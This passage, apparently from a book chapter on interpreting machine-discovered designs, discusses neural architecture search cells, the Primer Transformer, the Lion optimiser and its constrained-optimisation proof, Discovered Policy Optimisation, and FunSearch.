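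The search selects from seven operations. Two are separable convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels within each channel and then mix the channels. Two are dilated convolutions, which combine pixels that are further apart. Two are pooling operations, which summarise a patch of the image by one number. The seventh is a skip connection, which passes the signal on unchanged.

Node $k$ can choose its two sources from $k+1$ places, so the number of possible cells is

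$$\prod_{k=1}^{4} 7^2\,\frac{k(k+1)}{2} \approx 10^9.$$

A network also needs a second kind of cell, the reduction cell, which shrinks the image one third and two thirds of the way through. With both kinds of cell, there are about $10^{18}$ possible architectures.

In the cell that DARTS found, three of the four nodes take both signals directly from the cell's inputs. The fourth takes one signal from the cell's inputs and one from another node. DARTS found this cell by gradient methods, whereas AmoebaNet, another well-known cell, came from an evolutionary search.

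### Are searched cells better than random ones?

Before explaining why a searched cell works well, it makes sense to check that it works better than a cell nobody selected. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, did this for eight search methods on five image collections. For each method, they picked eight architectures at random from those it could have produced. They also ran the search eight times, and trained all sixteen architectures with the method's own training recipe. They then calculated the relative improvement from the average accuracies of the searched architectures, $Acc_m$, and the random ones, $Acc_r$:

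$$RI = 100 \times \frac{Acc_m - Acc_r}{Acc_r}.$$

In 13 of the 40 combinations of method and image collection, the architectures found by search did worse than random ones. DARTS did 0.32% better than random architectures on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, but 0.13% worse on a set of sports scenes. Only PDARTS did better than them on all five collections.

The training recipe affected accuracy much more than the search did. Yang and colleagues trained eight random architectures on CIFAR-10 with a plain recipe and with one that used all the techniques then popular, such as distorting the training images and training for longer. Accuracy differed by more than three percentage points between the recipes, while the best gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. Researchers who introduce a new search and a new recipe together can easily credit the architecture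 with an improvement that came from the recipe.

After training, 214 random DARTS cells had an average accuracy of 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and even the worst reached 96.18%. When 32 random architectures were retrained with a different random seed, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the two runs was 0.48, so about one pair of architectures in four swapped places. With this much noise, a search can easily select one cell over another for reasons unrelated to the cells themselves.

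Lindauer and Hutter (2019), in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, recommend comparing a new search method with random sampling, which takes one random design, and random search, which tries several and keeps the best. If a single random design does well, its performance comes from the set of possible designs and the training recipe. If random search does as well as the new method, the method's way of choosing designs adds nothing beyond trying many of them.

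A random baseline shows an analyst how much there is to explain. Explaining why the DARTS cell reaches 97% accuracy would mostly mean explaining what it has in common with random cells. The wiring may still matter, because most random cells may happen to contain the few connections that accuracy depends on.

### Cells that learn quickly

Different searches produce similar wiring, which is odd if searched cells are barely better than random ones. Shu, Wang and Cai (2019), in *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, examined five well-known cells and found that all of them were wide and shallow. They define depth as the number of connections on the longest path from the cell's inputs to its output, and width as the number of nodes that the inputs feed directly. A node counts as half if only one of its two connections comes from an input. The DARTS cell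 has a width of 3.5 and a depth of 3, while the maximum width for a cell of this size is 4 and the minimum depth is 2.

Shu and colleagues tested what this shape does by rewiring the cells at random without changing their operations. The original DARTS cell learned faster and more steadily than its rewired variants. At ten times the usual learning rate, one of the deeper variants didn't learn at all. When they instead kept the wiring and chose the operations at random, the speed of learning hardly changed. Since each experiment varied only one thing, they are good evidence that the wiring is what makes these cells quick to train.

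Shu and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason, which they work out for simplified cells with purely linear operations. In the widest cell, every node works directly on the input $x$, so node $i$ computes $W^{(i)}x$, where $W^{(i)}$ is its matrix of weights. In the narrowest cell, the nodes form a chain, and node $i$ computes $W^{(i)}W^{(i-1)}\cdots W^{(1)}x$. Training follows the gradient, the direction in which the error falls fastest, and it can take larger steps if the gradient changes slowly as the weights change. If $L^{(i)}$ limits how fast the gradient for node $i$ can change in the wide cell, the limit in the chain is

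$$\left(\prod_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda^{(j)}\right)L^{(i)},$$

where $\lambda^{(j)}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $W^{(j)}$, a measure of how much that matrix can stretch a signal. If every $\lambda$ is 1.5, the limit for the fourth node is $1.5^3$, or about 3.4 times as high. A higher limit doesn't prove that the gradient really changes faster. But when Shu and colleagues plotted the error around trained networks, the surface was smoother for the DARTS cell than for its deeper variants, as the theory suggests.

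Fast learning matters because a search usually scores candidates before they finish training. The AmoebaNet search, for example, trained each candidate for only a few epochs (passes through the training images). After full training, the advantage mostly disappeared. For every cell except AmoebaNet, at least one of 13 random rewirings ended up more accurate than the original. Shu and colleagues also rewired all five cells to be as wide and shallow as possible. This reduced every cell's error on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, but increased it on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset.

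The searches seem to have selected wide wiring because it speeds up learning, although the engineers wanted high final accuracy. A more direct test would be to repeat the searches with every candidate fully trained and see whether the preference for wide cells disappears.

### Patterns that good cells share

Statistics over many designs can reveal things that no single design shows. In *Interpretable Neural Architecture Search via Bayesian Optimisation with Weisfeiler-Lehman Kernels*, Ru, Wan and colleagues (2020) looked for motifs, small patterns of connected operations that occur in many architectures. They labelled each node with its operation, then gave it a new label that combined its own label with those of its neighbours, such as "a 3 × 3 convolution next to the input". Repeating the relabelling produces labels for larger patterns, and each architecture is then described by how often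 each pattern occurs in it.

A statistical model then learns to predict accuracy from these counts. The derivative of the prediction with respect to a motif's count estimates how much another copy of that motif would raise or lower accuracy. Ru and colleagues average this derivative over the architectures that contain the motif and divide by the standard deviation, so a motif that helps in some architectures and hurts in others gets a low score.

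Researchers extracted the best and worst motifs from 300 architectures in a public benchmark and tested them on 1,000 others. Architectures with a good motif tended to be more accurate, and motifs found on CIFAR-10 also worked on two other image datasets. In DARTS cells, the good motifs often combined several parallel convolutions from the input with a skip connection.

The evidence for the DARTS motifs is weaker, because Ru and colleagues checked them on the same architectures they extracted them from. Those architectures also came from a search that trained small networks for only 50 epochs. A motif with many connections to the input could therefore score well because it speeds up learning, as Shu and colleagues' results suggest. Ru and colleagues suspected that connections near the inputs matter more than other connections, but left this for others to test.

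### Removing operations and rebuilding the cell

Wan, Ru and their co-authors later changed the operations themselves. For an operation on one connection of a cell $\alpha$, they considered the set $\mathcal{N}$ of all cells that differ from $\alpha$ only there, either in the operation or in one end of the connection. The operation's importance is the average change in accuracy $y$:

$$OI = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}|}\sum_{\alpha_m\in\mathcal{N}} y(\alpha_m) - y(\alpha).$$

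A large negative value means that almost any replacement makes the cell worse. Training all these neighbours would have taken far too long, so Wan and colleagues used predictions from a model built on more than 50,000 trained architectures. Among the best 5% of those architectures, only a fraction of the operations had an effect clearly above the noise.

Researchers ran an ablation study on 30 architectures, each with 16 operations, eight in the normal cell and eight in the reduction cell. They disabled operations one after another and trained a new network from scratch each time. On average, they could disable six of the least important operations before accuracy fell detectably. Disabling the two most important operations did as much damage as disabling almost half of the operations, starting with the least important.

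They disabled the operations before training, so other parts of the network could learn to take over the missing work. Removing an operation after training shows whether that particular network relies on it, because the remaining weights have adapted to its presence. Removing an operation before training may therefore have no effect on the architecture's performance, even if every network trained with that operation depends on it.

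Wan and colleagues deleted the unimportant operations and searched the remaining graphs for recurring patterns. They found residual links, in which a skip connection carries a cell's input past a convolution and adds it to the result, in 98.5% of the best architectures and about half of random ones. Human designers had made this pattern famous years earlier with the network ResNet. Skip connections elsewhere in the cell didn't help.

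Wan and colleagues then tried to rebuild good cells from two rules. They generated random cells with a residual link from each input to the first node and only separable convolutions everywhere else. They trained 30 of these cells, and nearly all performed about as well as the best searched ones. In larger networks, two of them had errors of 2.27% and 2.29% on CIFAR-10, while nine published cells ranged from 2.27% to 2.92%.

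They also edited the nine published cells to fit the rules. The DARTS cell needed only one change to its normal cell, and its error went from 2.44% to 2.36%. Six of the nine improved, and the other three got worse by at most 0.04 points, which is within the noise. In each edited network, the reduction cell was a copy of the normal cell, so searching for a separate one had improved accuracy very little.

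The two rules explain most of what makes a DARTS cell good, and anyone can use them to make another good one. They don't explain why residual links help training, and the searches may have missed good cells of a completely different kind. It is hardly surprising that the searches rediscovered a human design, since people chose the seven operations already knowing they were useful.

### Primer, an evolved Transformer program

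*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) used a search with much smaller building blocks to try to improve the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A Transformer's attention layers compute a query, a key and a value for each word in a text. They compare a word's query with the keys of the words up to that point to determine how much of each value to use. Feed-forward layers then process each position separately.

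The genotype was a program for one block of such layers, written in basic TensorFlow operations such as addition, logarithm and matrix multiplication. Mutations inserted, deleted, swapped or altered instructions. To score a program, the search trained a model with it and measured its perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the next word better. Every candidate had the same maximum training time, so a change that slowed each step could still improve the score if training then needed sufficiently fewer steps.

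Because 78% of random programs as long as the Transformer's became numerically unstable within five minutes of training, So and colleagues started the search from copies of the Transformer. After about 25,000 candidates, the program had grown from 39 lines to 55.

Starting the search from a Transformer also made the winner, Primer, much easier to analyse, because the researchers could list every difference between the two and test each one separately. In the insertion study they added one change to an ordinary Transformer, and in the ablation study they removed one change from Primer. These correspond to adding a part first and adding it last when calculating a Shapley value. They repeated both studies in a second software library, in case a change worked only with the code used in the search.

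Three changes helped in every test: squaring an activation function, adding a small convolution to the attention layers, and widening the feed-forward layer. The wider feed-forward layer lost much of its benefit in larger models.

Some of the other changes the search made to Primer have no general benefit. Primer multiplies some of its internal signals by −1.12, which made no difference to quality, probably because the surrounding weights can adapt to any constant factor. Another change, which adds learned multipliers to the attention layer, works only if all texts have the same length, as they did during the search. Primer also computes its queries from its keys, which generally made the model worse. The search may have kept this change because it helped an earlier program or because it came along with a better mutation.

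### Two changes, tested alone

An activation function is a simple nonlinear step between layers. The original Transformer uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Primer squares the result:

$$\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(x,0), \qquad \text{squared ReLU}(x) = \max(x,0)^2.$$

The other change comes just after the attention layer computes its queries, keys and values. Primer mixes each of these with its two predecessors in the text. For one channel at position $t$,

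$$y_t = a\,x_t + b\,x_{t-1} + c\,x_{t-2},$$

where training sets $a$, $b$ and $c$ separately for each channel. This is a depthwise convolution. So and colleagues call a Transformer with only these two changes Primer-EZ. The table gives results for small models with about 35 million weights, in the library used for the search. The speed-up is the factor by which a model reduces the computation needed to match the fully trained Transformer.

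| Model | Perplexity | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 35.44 | 1 |
| Transformer with the convolution only | 34.26 | 1.76 |
| Primer-EZ (both changes) | 33.53 | 2.34 |
| Full Primer | 33.77 | 2.12 |

Primer-EZ adds only two of Primer's changes to the Transformer: squared ReLU activations and a depthwise convolution after each query, key and value projection. It did slightly better than full Primer in one comparison and slightly worse in another, on different hardware. Almost all of Primer's advantage therefore seems to come from these two changes.

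Besides the insertion study, So and colleagues tested squared ReLU without the convolution in Synthesizer, a Transformer variant with a substitute for attention that needs less computation. The change lowered perplexity from 19.57 to 18.83 and gave a speed-up factor of 1.96. In ordinary Transformers, squared ReLU also outperformed the other activation functions they tried.

"Primer: Searching for Efficient Transformers for Language Modeling" gives a partial explanation of why squared ReLU, which its search found, works well. Some successful Transformers use a gated function, ReGLU, which multiplies two signals, $Ux \odot \max(Vx,0)$, where $U$ and $V$ are weight matrices and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. If $U$ and $V$ are the same, each entry $u$ of $Ux$ becomes $u^2$ when it is positive and zero otherwise, which is squared ReLU. So squared ReLU may provide the benefit of gating without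 a second matrix. But this doesn't explain why multiplying signals helps.

The experiments narrowed down which details of the convolution matter. Wider convolutions didn't help and sometimes hurt. Using a standard separable convolution, which works on each channel before mixing them, reduced the speed-up from 1.76 to 1.54. These experiments don't show how a trained model uses its access to the two previous words, which depends on its weights.

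The two changes also worked outside the conditions of the search. With 537 million weights, Primer matched the original T5, a well-known Transformer, using 4.2 times less computation. But in models that fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, a version of Primer-EZ did little better than a Transformer with improvements people had already found. The changes seem to help specifically with the kind of training the search used.

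### Architectures proposed by language models

In recent searches, language models propose the changes. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) present ASI-ARCH, a system that proposes architectures, runs the experiments, analyses the results and uses them in the next round. They applied it to linear attention, a family of alternatives to the Transformer's attention that need less computation. Linear attention keeps a running memory of fixed size, whereas ordinary attention compares every word with all earlier ones.

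Xu and colleagues report that ASI-ARCH found 105 state-of-the-art architectures in 1,773 experiments. They measure progress from DeltaNet, an earlier linear-attention design. Their best architecture's improvement over DeltaNet was nearly three times that of Mamba2, which human researchers designed. They also analyse which parts of ASI-ARCH contributed to its success, which is useful for building better search systems but doesn't show which parts of the architectures make them good. To find that out, one would have to add and remove each difference from DeltaNet separately, as So and colleagues did with the Transformer.

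A second paper, *ASI-Evolve* (2026), also reports 1,773 rounds and 105 successful architectures, so it probably describes the same search and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. It reports that the 105 architectures surpassed DeltaNet in a verification phase, which is a lower standard than "state of the art" because Mamba2 also surpasses DeltaNet.

An independent check would retrain the architectures with new random seeds and different code. New seeds matter more when there are so many candidates. If all 1,773 designs were only as good as DeltaNet, and a design counted as better when it scored two standard deviations higher in a single run, about 40 would pass by luck. A verification phase should catch most of these if it uses fresh training runs.

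A random baseline would also need to account for the system's starting material. According to *ASI-Evolve*, the system started with about 150 notes from 100 papers on linear attention and related designs. Its proposals are therefore informed by human work and could easily resemble human designs. A fairer baseline might combine ideas from the same papers at random. The system also tests whether a design has access to the words it is supposed to predict, a flaw that would produce an excellent but meaningless score.

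Language models can make a design easier to describe. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) reports a search that evaluated 63 candidates and selected one called Context-First DeltaNet. Existing designs in this family store information about earlier words in a matrix $S$ and use it to predict a word's value from its key $k$. The new design adds a vector $b$ that is the same for every key, so the prediction is essentially $b + Sk$. After each word, the design updates $b$ first and then adjusts $S$ to fit the remaining error. This resembles fitting a line to data by setting its height first and then its slope.

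The paper compares the design with three existing ones, in small models and at about 1.3 billion weights, and concludes that it remains effective at the larger size. None of the three comes from ASI-ARCH, so the comparison isn't evidence for or against that system's claims. The comparison also tests the design as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the order of the updates is what helps. Training the same design with the vector and the matrix updated at the same time could test that.

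## Optimisers and learning rules found by search

Any network needs an optimiser, a rule that turns the network's errors into changes to its weights. An optimiser a few lines long can train a network with billions of weights. Researchers have also used search to find optimisers, and some of these are short enough for mathematicians to prove what they do.

### Evolving an optimiser

An optimiser's main input is the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how steeply the error rises as that weight increases. The simplest optimiser subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. AdamW, the usual choice for large networks when the search took place, keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. It also applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step.

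*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a search that started from AdamW. Each candidate was a short program, and each statement in it applied one of more than 40 mathematical functions. A mutation inserted a statement, deleted one or changed one of a statement's arguments. The search repeatedly picked two programs at random from a population of 1,000, added a mutated copy of the better one and removed the oldest in the population. It scored a candidate by using it to train a small network for up to 20 minutes, then measuring the network's accuracy or perplexity on held-out data.

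One search ran on 100 chips for three days and produced 200,000 to 300,000 programs. Random sampling alone was not enough, as the best of two million random programs was clearly worse than AdamW.

The optimiser was meant for training tasks that could be more than 10,000 times larger than these trials. In many runs, fitness kept rising after performance on larger tasks had started to fall. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on tasks 10 and then 100 times larger, and dropped those that no longer beat the baseline. One of the programs that passed became Lion.

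### From 21 statements to six

The raw program has 21 statements. The researchers first removed those that couldn't affect its output, using a tracing program that recorded which statements each variable's value depended on. For example, the raw program takes the square root of 0.627, then the hyperbolic tangent of that, then the cosine, and stores the result as the learning rate, but nothing uses the learning rate after that point.

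Thompson did something similar when he traced every route to his chip's output pin. The method is more reliable for programs because they have no stray connections.

By the end of a typical search, about 70% of the statements were redundant. The researchers allowed this on purpose because each mutation changes only one statement, so an unused statement can be a step towards a later improvement, much as the neutral checkerboard was in the cellular automata.

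Removing eight redundant statements and regrouping the multiplications by the learning rate leaves 12 statements. In the table, $g$ is the gradient, $w$ the weights, $u$ the update, and $m$ and $v$ the two variables the program can carry from one step to the next.

| What the program does | Statements | In the published rule |
|---|---|---|
| Limits the overall size of $g$ | 1 | Removed |
| Replaces $g$ with $\arcsin g$ | 1 | Removed |
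| Sets $m$ to $0.9v + 0.1g$ | 1 | Kept |
| Sets $u$ to $m/\sqrt{m^2}$ | 3 | One sign function |
| Sets $v$ to $1.109m - 0.109g$ | 1 | Rewritten as a running average |
| Adds $0.46w$ to $u$ | 2 | Kept, with adjustable strength |
| Multiplies $u$ by 0.0002 times the learning rate | 2 | One multiplication |
| Sets $m$ to $\cosh u$ | 1 | Removed |

The hyperbolic cosine in the last row has no effect because the next training step overwrites $m$ before using it. The tracing program missed this because it followed one step at a time, and $m$ is an output of that step.

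Removing both the size limit and the arcsine did not reduce quality, but removing the limit alone might have broken the program. The arcsine is defined only between −1 and 1, and the limit may have kept the gradient within that range.

The program computes the sign of $m$ indirectly, by dividing $m$ by $\sqrt{m^2}$, which is its absolute value. The result is 1 if $m$ is positive and −1 if it is negative. The available functions included a sign function, so one statement would have been enough. The longer calculation may be left over from AdamW, which also divides $m$ by a square root, but this could be confirmed only by examining the program's ancestors.

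The two statements that mix $g$ with $m$ and $v$ take a little algebra. Substituting one into the other gives

$$v_{\text{new}} = 1.109\,(0.9v + 0.1g) - 0.109g \approx 0.998v + 0.002g,$$

so $v$ is an ordinary running average of past gradients, and the program doesn't need to carry $m$ from one step to the next. Chen and colleagues rounded the constants to 0.9 and 1.1, which gives 0.99 instead of 0.998. This makes a bigger difference than it seems. An average with 0.99 reaches back about 100 steps, while one with 0.998 reaches back more than 500. The published rule is therefore a close relative of the evolved program, not an exact simplification, and the evidence that it works comes from tests of the published rule itself.

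With $\theta$ for the weights, $\eta$ for the learning rate and $\lambda$ for the strength of weight decay, Lion is

$$c_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t,$$
$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\big(\text{sign}(c_t) + \lambda\,\theta_{t-1}\big),$$
$$m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t,$$

where $\beta_1$ is normally 0.9 and $\beta_2$ is 0.99. (The $m$ in these equations is the running average that the evolved program called $v$.)

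Apart from weight decay, Lion moves every weight by exactly $\eta$ at each step, whatever the size of the weight's gradient. It also saves memory by storing one running average where AdamW stores two. One image model that needed 16 chips with AdamW fitted on eight with Lion.

The two constants let Lion keep a long memory and still respond to the newest gradient, which counts about eleven times as much in $c_t$ as the one before it. The researchers tested whether this matters by using the same constant in both places. With two different constants, Lion had trained an image model to 80.77% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The accuracy fell to 79.54% with 0.9 in both places and to 79.90% with 0.99. AdamW reached 80.12%, so Lion did better than AdamW in this test only when its two constants differed.

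### Weight decay as a box

None of this says what problem Lion solves. Weight decay was already in AdamW, and people often think of it as a mild preference for small weights. Later in 2023, Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts*, proved that in Lion it does something else. (Lizhang Chen led this work, while Xiangning Chen led the search.) Lion minimises the loss $f$, the measure of error, inside a box:

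$$\min_x f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad -\frac{1}{\lambda} \le x_i \le \frac{1}{\lambda} \text{ for every weight } x_i.$$

A single weight is enough to see how this works. Let $\lambda$ be 0.1, so that the box runs from −10 to 10, and let the loss be $(x-15)^2/2$. The gradient is $x - 15$, which is negative for any $x$ below 15. Once the running average is negative too, its sign is −1 and each step changes $x$ by

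$$\eta\,(1 - 0.1x).$$

This is positive below 10 and zero at 10, so $x$ stops there. The push towards 15 has constant strength, while the pull of weight decay grows with $x$ until the two are equal.

Now let the loss be $(x-4)^2/2$. Just below 4, a step raises $x$ by $0.6\eta$, and just above 4, a step lowers it by $1.4\eta$. Under Lion, $x$ therefore hovers around 4, and stays closer to it as the learning rate shrinks. In the long run, about seven in ten steps raise $x$. Weight decay changes how often Lion steps in each direction but hardly affects where $x$ settles.

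An ordinary squared penalty of the same strength would add $0.1x^2/2$ to the loss. The minimum would be where $15 - x = 0.1x$ in the first case and $4 - x = 0.1x$ in the second.

| Loss | Lion settles at | Minimum with squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $(x-15)^2/2$ | 10 | 13.6 |
| $(x-4)^2/2$ | near 4 | 3.6 |

The penalty pulls both answers towards zero. Lion cuts off the one outside the box and leaves the other alone.

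### How the proof works

The proof has one part for weights outside the box and another for weights inside it. If $x$ is 12, for example, the sign term can push it outwards by at most $\eta$, but weight decay pulls it inwards by $1.2\eta$. The excess over 10 therefore shrinks by at least a fraction $\lambda\eta$ at every step, so the weight approaches the box exponentially fast.

Inside the box, it would be convenient to show that the loss falls at every step, but it doesn't. The running average can carry a weight past the minimum and up the other side, like a ball rolling through a valley. The proof instead uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like the energy of a system with friction and never increases. For one weight, it is

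$$H(x,m) = f(x) + c\,\big(|m| - \lambda x m\big),$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $m$ is here the running average of the negative gradient. Since $\lambda x$ lies between −1 and 1 inside the box, the expression in brackets is never negative, and it is zero when $m$ is zero. Minimising $H$ over both variables therefore also minimises $f$. Lizhang Chen and colleagues found this function by starting from known inequalities and, as they put it, "working backwards with some guesswork".

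The proof covers infinitely small steps, and a separate analysis covers finite ones. The proof guarantees that Lion approaches a stationary point, where the loss does not slope downhill in any direction the box allows. For a neural network, that need not be the point with the lowest loss in the box.

The researchers also tested the theory's predictions. They trained ResNet-18, an image network, with $\lambda = 10$. All its weights should then end up between −0.1 and 0.1, and they did within about 200 steps. With no weight decay, the weights kept growing. In a small example whose minimum lies at 1.5, weight decay should not raise the final loss until $\lambda$ exceeds 1/1.5, or about 0.67. The loss began to rise at about 0.6. A squared penalty would have raised it at any strength, so this result helps distinguish the two accounts.

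The search may still have kept weight decay for a reason other than the box. Weight decay in the evolved program has a strength of 0.46, which gives a box from about −2.2 to 2.2. The weights of ResNet-18 started out mostly between −0.2 and 0.2. If the small networks in the search had weights of similar size, the box never restricted them. The box would then be part of weight decay's causal role in Lion but not its selected effect.

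### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem describes where Lion ends up, but doesn't explain why it trains large networks well. The same proof covers a family of optimisers, Lion-K, in which the slope of another convex (bowl-shaped) function $K$ replaces the sign. The family includes several older methods, such as plain signed gradient descent, so belonging to it can't explain why Lion does better than the other members.

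Xiangning Chen and colleagues suggest that Lion's use of the sign adds noise, which stops the network from fitting its training data too closely. In one comparison, an image model trained with Lion had a higher training loss than one trained with AdamW (0.75 against 0.61) but was more accurate on new images (77.44% against 75.48%). When the researchers added random noise to the trained weights, the loss rose to 1.37 for Lion and 3.74 for AdamW. These results fit their suggestion, but the comparison replaces the entire optimiser, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the sign.

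An explanation would also have to cover the cases where Lion has little or no advantage. On ResNet-50, its accuracy was 76.45% against AdamW's 76.34%. Language models of up to 7.5 billion weights, trained on a very large collection of text, reached the same perplexity with Lion as with Adafactor, another standard optimiser.

The theory has turned out to be useful for a design that did not come from a search. Muon is an optimiser that people designed for matrices of weights. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, showed that it belongs to the Lion-K family. Lion replaces each entry of the averaged gradient with its sign. Muon instead changes the matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main directions, and sets all the nonzero ones to 1. The difference is easy to see on a small matrix:

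$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\text{Lion}}\; \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\text{Muon}}\; \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, Muon keeps every singular value of the weight matrix at or below $1/\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, no layer can stretch its input more than tenfold. The convergence proof assumes a smooth loss, limited gradient noise and a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace. Like the theorem about Lion, the proof doesn't explain why Muon trains networks quickly.

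The family also helps engineers predict the effects of modifying Lion. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), a survey, notes that the sign function's abrupt jump can prevent some models from converging, and describes a variant that uses the smooth arctangent. In Lion-K theory, a continuous replacement adds a penalty to the loss. If the one-weight example used $c_t$ itself when it lies between −1 and 1, and its sign otherwise, the two answers would be 10 and 3.6. The box would remain, but the second answer would match the one given by the squared penalty.

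Another search has since found sign-based updates. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) presents this as independent support for them, although its optimiser also retains parts of Adam, the method AdamW is based on. The search tested each candidate for only 500 training steps, so sign-based updates may have done well simply because they help at the start of training, as wide cells did well in architecture search because they learn quickly.

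### A learning rule read from a picture

The proof for Lion came after the search, whereas *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (Lu, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) searched only among rules that already had a guarantee.

Their rules are for reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and receives rewards. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The advantage $A$ of an action is how much better the action is than the policy's average. The ratio $r$ is an action's new probability divided by its old one. A popular method, PPO, raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, but stops doing so once $r$ has moved a set distance from 1.

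In a framework called mirror learning, each update maximises the average of

$$rA - f(r,A),$$

where $f$, the drift function, is a penalty for changing the policy. If $f$ is never negative, and both $f$ and its slope are zero at $r = 1$, no update makes the policy worse and the policy converges to the best possible one. PPO fits this template. (In practice, agents maximise the expression only approximately, from limited experience, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to them.)

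Lu and colleagues made $f$ a small neural network with 128 hidden neurons, built so that any weights would satisfy the conditions. They started it close to PPO's drift function and improved it with evolution strategies. This method makes random changes to the weights, trains agents with each variant, and moves the weights towards the changes that produced better agents. The search took two days and used a single simulated robot called Ant. They named the result Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO).

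Lu and colleagues limited the network's inputs to two quantities, $r$ and $A$, partly so that a single picture could show its behaviour over their whole useful range. They drew a heat map of the slope of $rA - f$ with respect to $r$. The update raises the action's probability where the slope is positive and lowers it where the slope is negative.

The map differs from PPO's in two main ways. When a bad action has already become much less likely, PPO stops lowering its probability, but LPO raises it again slightly. When a good action has become more likely, PPO abruptly stops raising its probability, whereas LPO tapers off gradually and raises it only weakly when the advantage is extreme. Lu and colleagues point out that extreme advantages may be errors in the agent's estimates.

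They then wrote down a formula with these features:

$$f(r,A) = \begin{cases} \text{ReLU}\big((r-1)A - \alpha\tanh((r-1)A/\alpha)\big) & \text{if } A \ge 0,\\[4pt] \text{ReLU}\big(\log(r)A - \beta\tanh(\log(r)A/\beta)\big) & \text{if } A < 0, \end{cases}$$

with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.6$. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

For an action with an advantage of −1, the slope is −0.84 at 80% of the action's old probability, so the update keeps lowering the probability. At 50%, the slope is +0.34, so the update raises it again. As an action's probability doubles, the slope falls from 1 to 0.79 if the advantage is 1, and from 4 to 0.28 if the advantage is 4. Once both probabilities have doubled, the update therefore favours the action with the higher advantage less strongly than the other.

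This formula is Discovered Policy Optimisation, and testing it against the network is a rebuild test. Over ten runs per task, it matched LPO and did better than PPO in most of the simulated environments, although the search had used only Ant and nobody had retuned the settings for either new rule. On Ant, agents trained with either LPO or the formula also spread their choices over more actions than those trained with PPO. This shared effect makes it more likely that the formula works the same way as the network.

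The formula leaves out one feature of the map, some sharp spikes near $r = 1$. Adding them did not improve performance, and they did not appear when the search started from scratch instead of near PPO. Lu and colleagues suspect the spikes come from how the network represents its inputs.

The comparison tests both halves of the formula together. Testing each half separately, with PPO's rule for the other sign of $A$, would show how much each contributes. Lu and colleagues also warn that their rule may be fitted to details of the PPO code they built it on.

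### A rule that is still a network

In 2022, Lu and colleagues wrote that learning rules found with few restrictions had not yet outperformed those designed by people. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) presented one that did. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), this rule did better than earlier hand-designed rules on Atari games and also worked on benchmarks that were not used to discover it. Disco103, a version trained on a more varied set of environments, did better still.

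The rule has much more freedom than LPO. In most reinforcement learning, people decide what an agent should predict, usually its future reward. An earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, introduced rules that also determine what the agent predicts and how it learns from those predictions. Nobody assigns a meaning to these predictions, so an analyst first has to find out what they represent.

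Oh and colleagues recovered part of this by finding that the predictions identify upcoming events, such as large rewards, and changes in how widely the agent will spread its choices. This describes what agents learn to predict under the rule, but not the rule itself. Disco103 is available only as a large set of network weights, and there is no two-line formula that could replace them.

In a rebuild test, researchers could use the existing description of Disco103 to write a rule by hand that trains agents to predict large rewards and the future spread of their choices, then compare the two rules. If agents learned about as well with the handwritten rule, those predictions would account for most of Disco103's advantage. If they learned much worse, the advantage would have to come from other predictions or from how the network uses the predictions.

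## Programs evolved with a language model

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve evolve ordinary programs written by a language model, so there is code to read, unlike with Disco103, which is a network. ASI-ARCH proposes network architectures in much the same way. The evolved programs often have sensible variable names and helpful-looking comments. Some are easier to interpret than a network or an evolved circuit, but others are baffling even though they are short and tidy.

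### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolves short Python functions. The user supplies the fitness function, called the evaluator, and usually a skeleton, which is a program that is complete except for one function. In a packing problem, for example, the skeleton puts each item in the bin with the highest priority, and the search evolves only the function that calculates the priorities.

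In each round, FunSearch picks two earlier versions of the function from its database, favouring high scores and short programs. It sorts them by score, names them priority_v0 and priority_v1, and adds the header of a new function, priority_v2. A language model continues the text by writing that function. FunSearch runs the new function, discards it if it fails, and otherwise stores it with its score. The database is divided into separate populations called islands. From time to time, FunSearch empties the worst half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of one of the best programs from the surviving islands. The published results took about a million samples from the language model.

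This variation is only partly blind. The language model has learned from code that people wrote, and the numbered names imply that each version should improve on the last. But the model proposes each program before it is scored, so selection is still needed to pick out the ones that score well.

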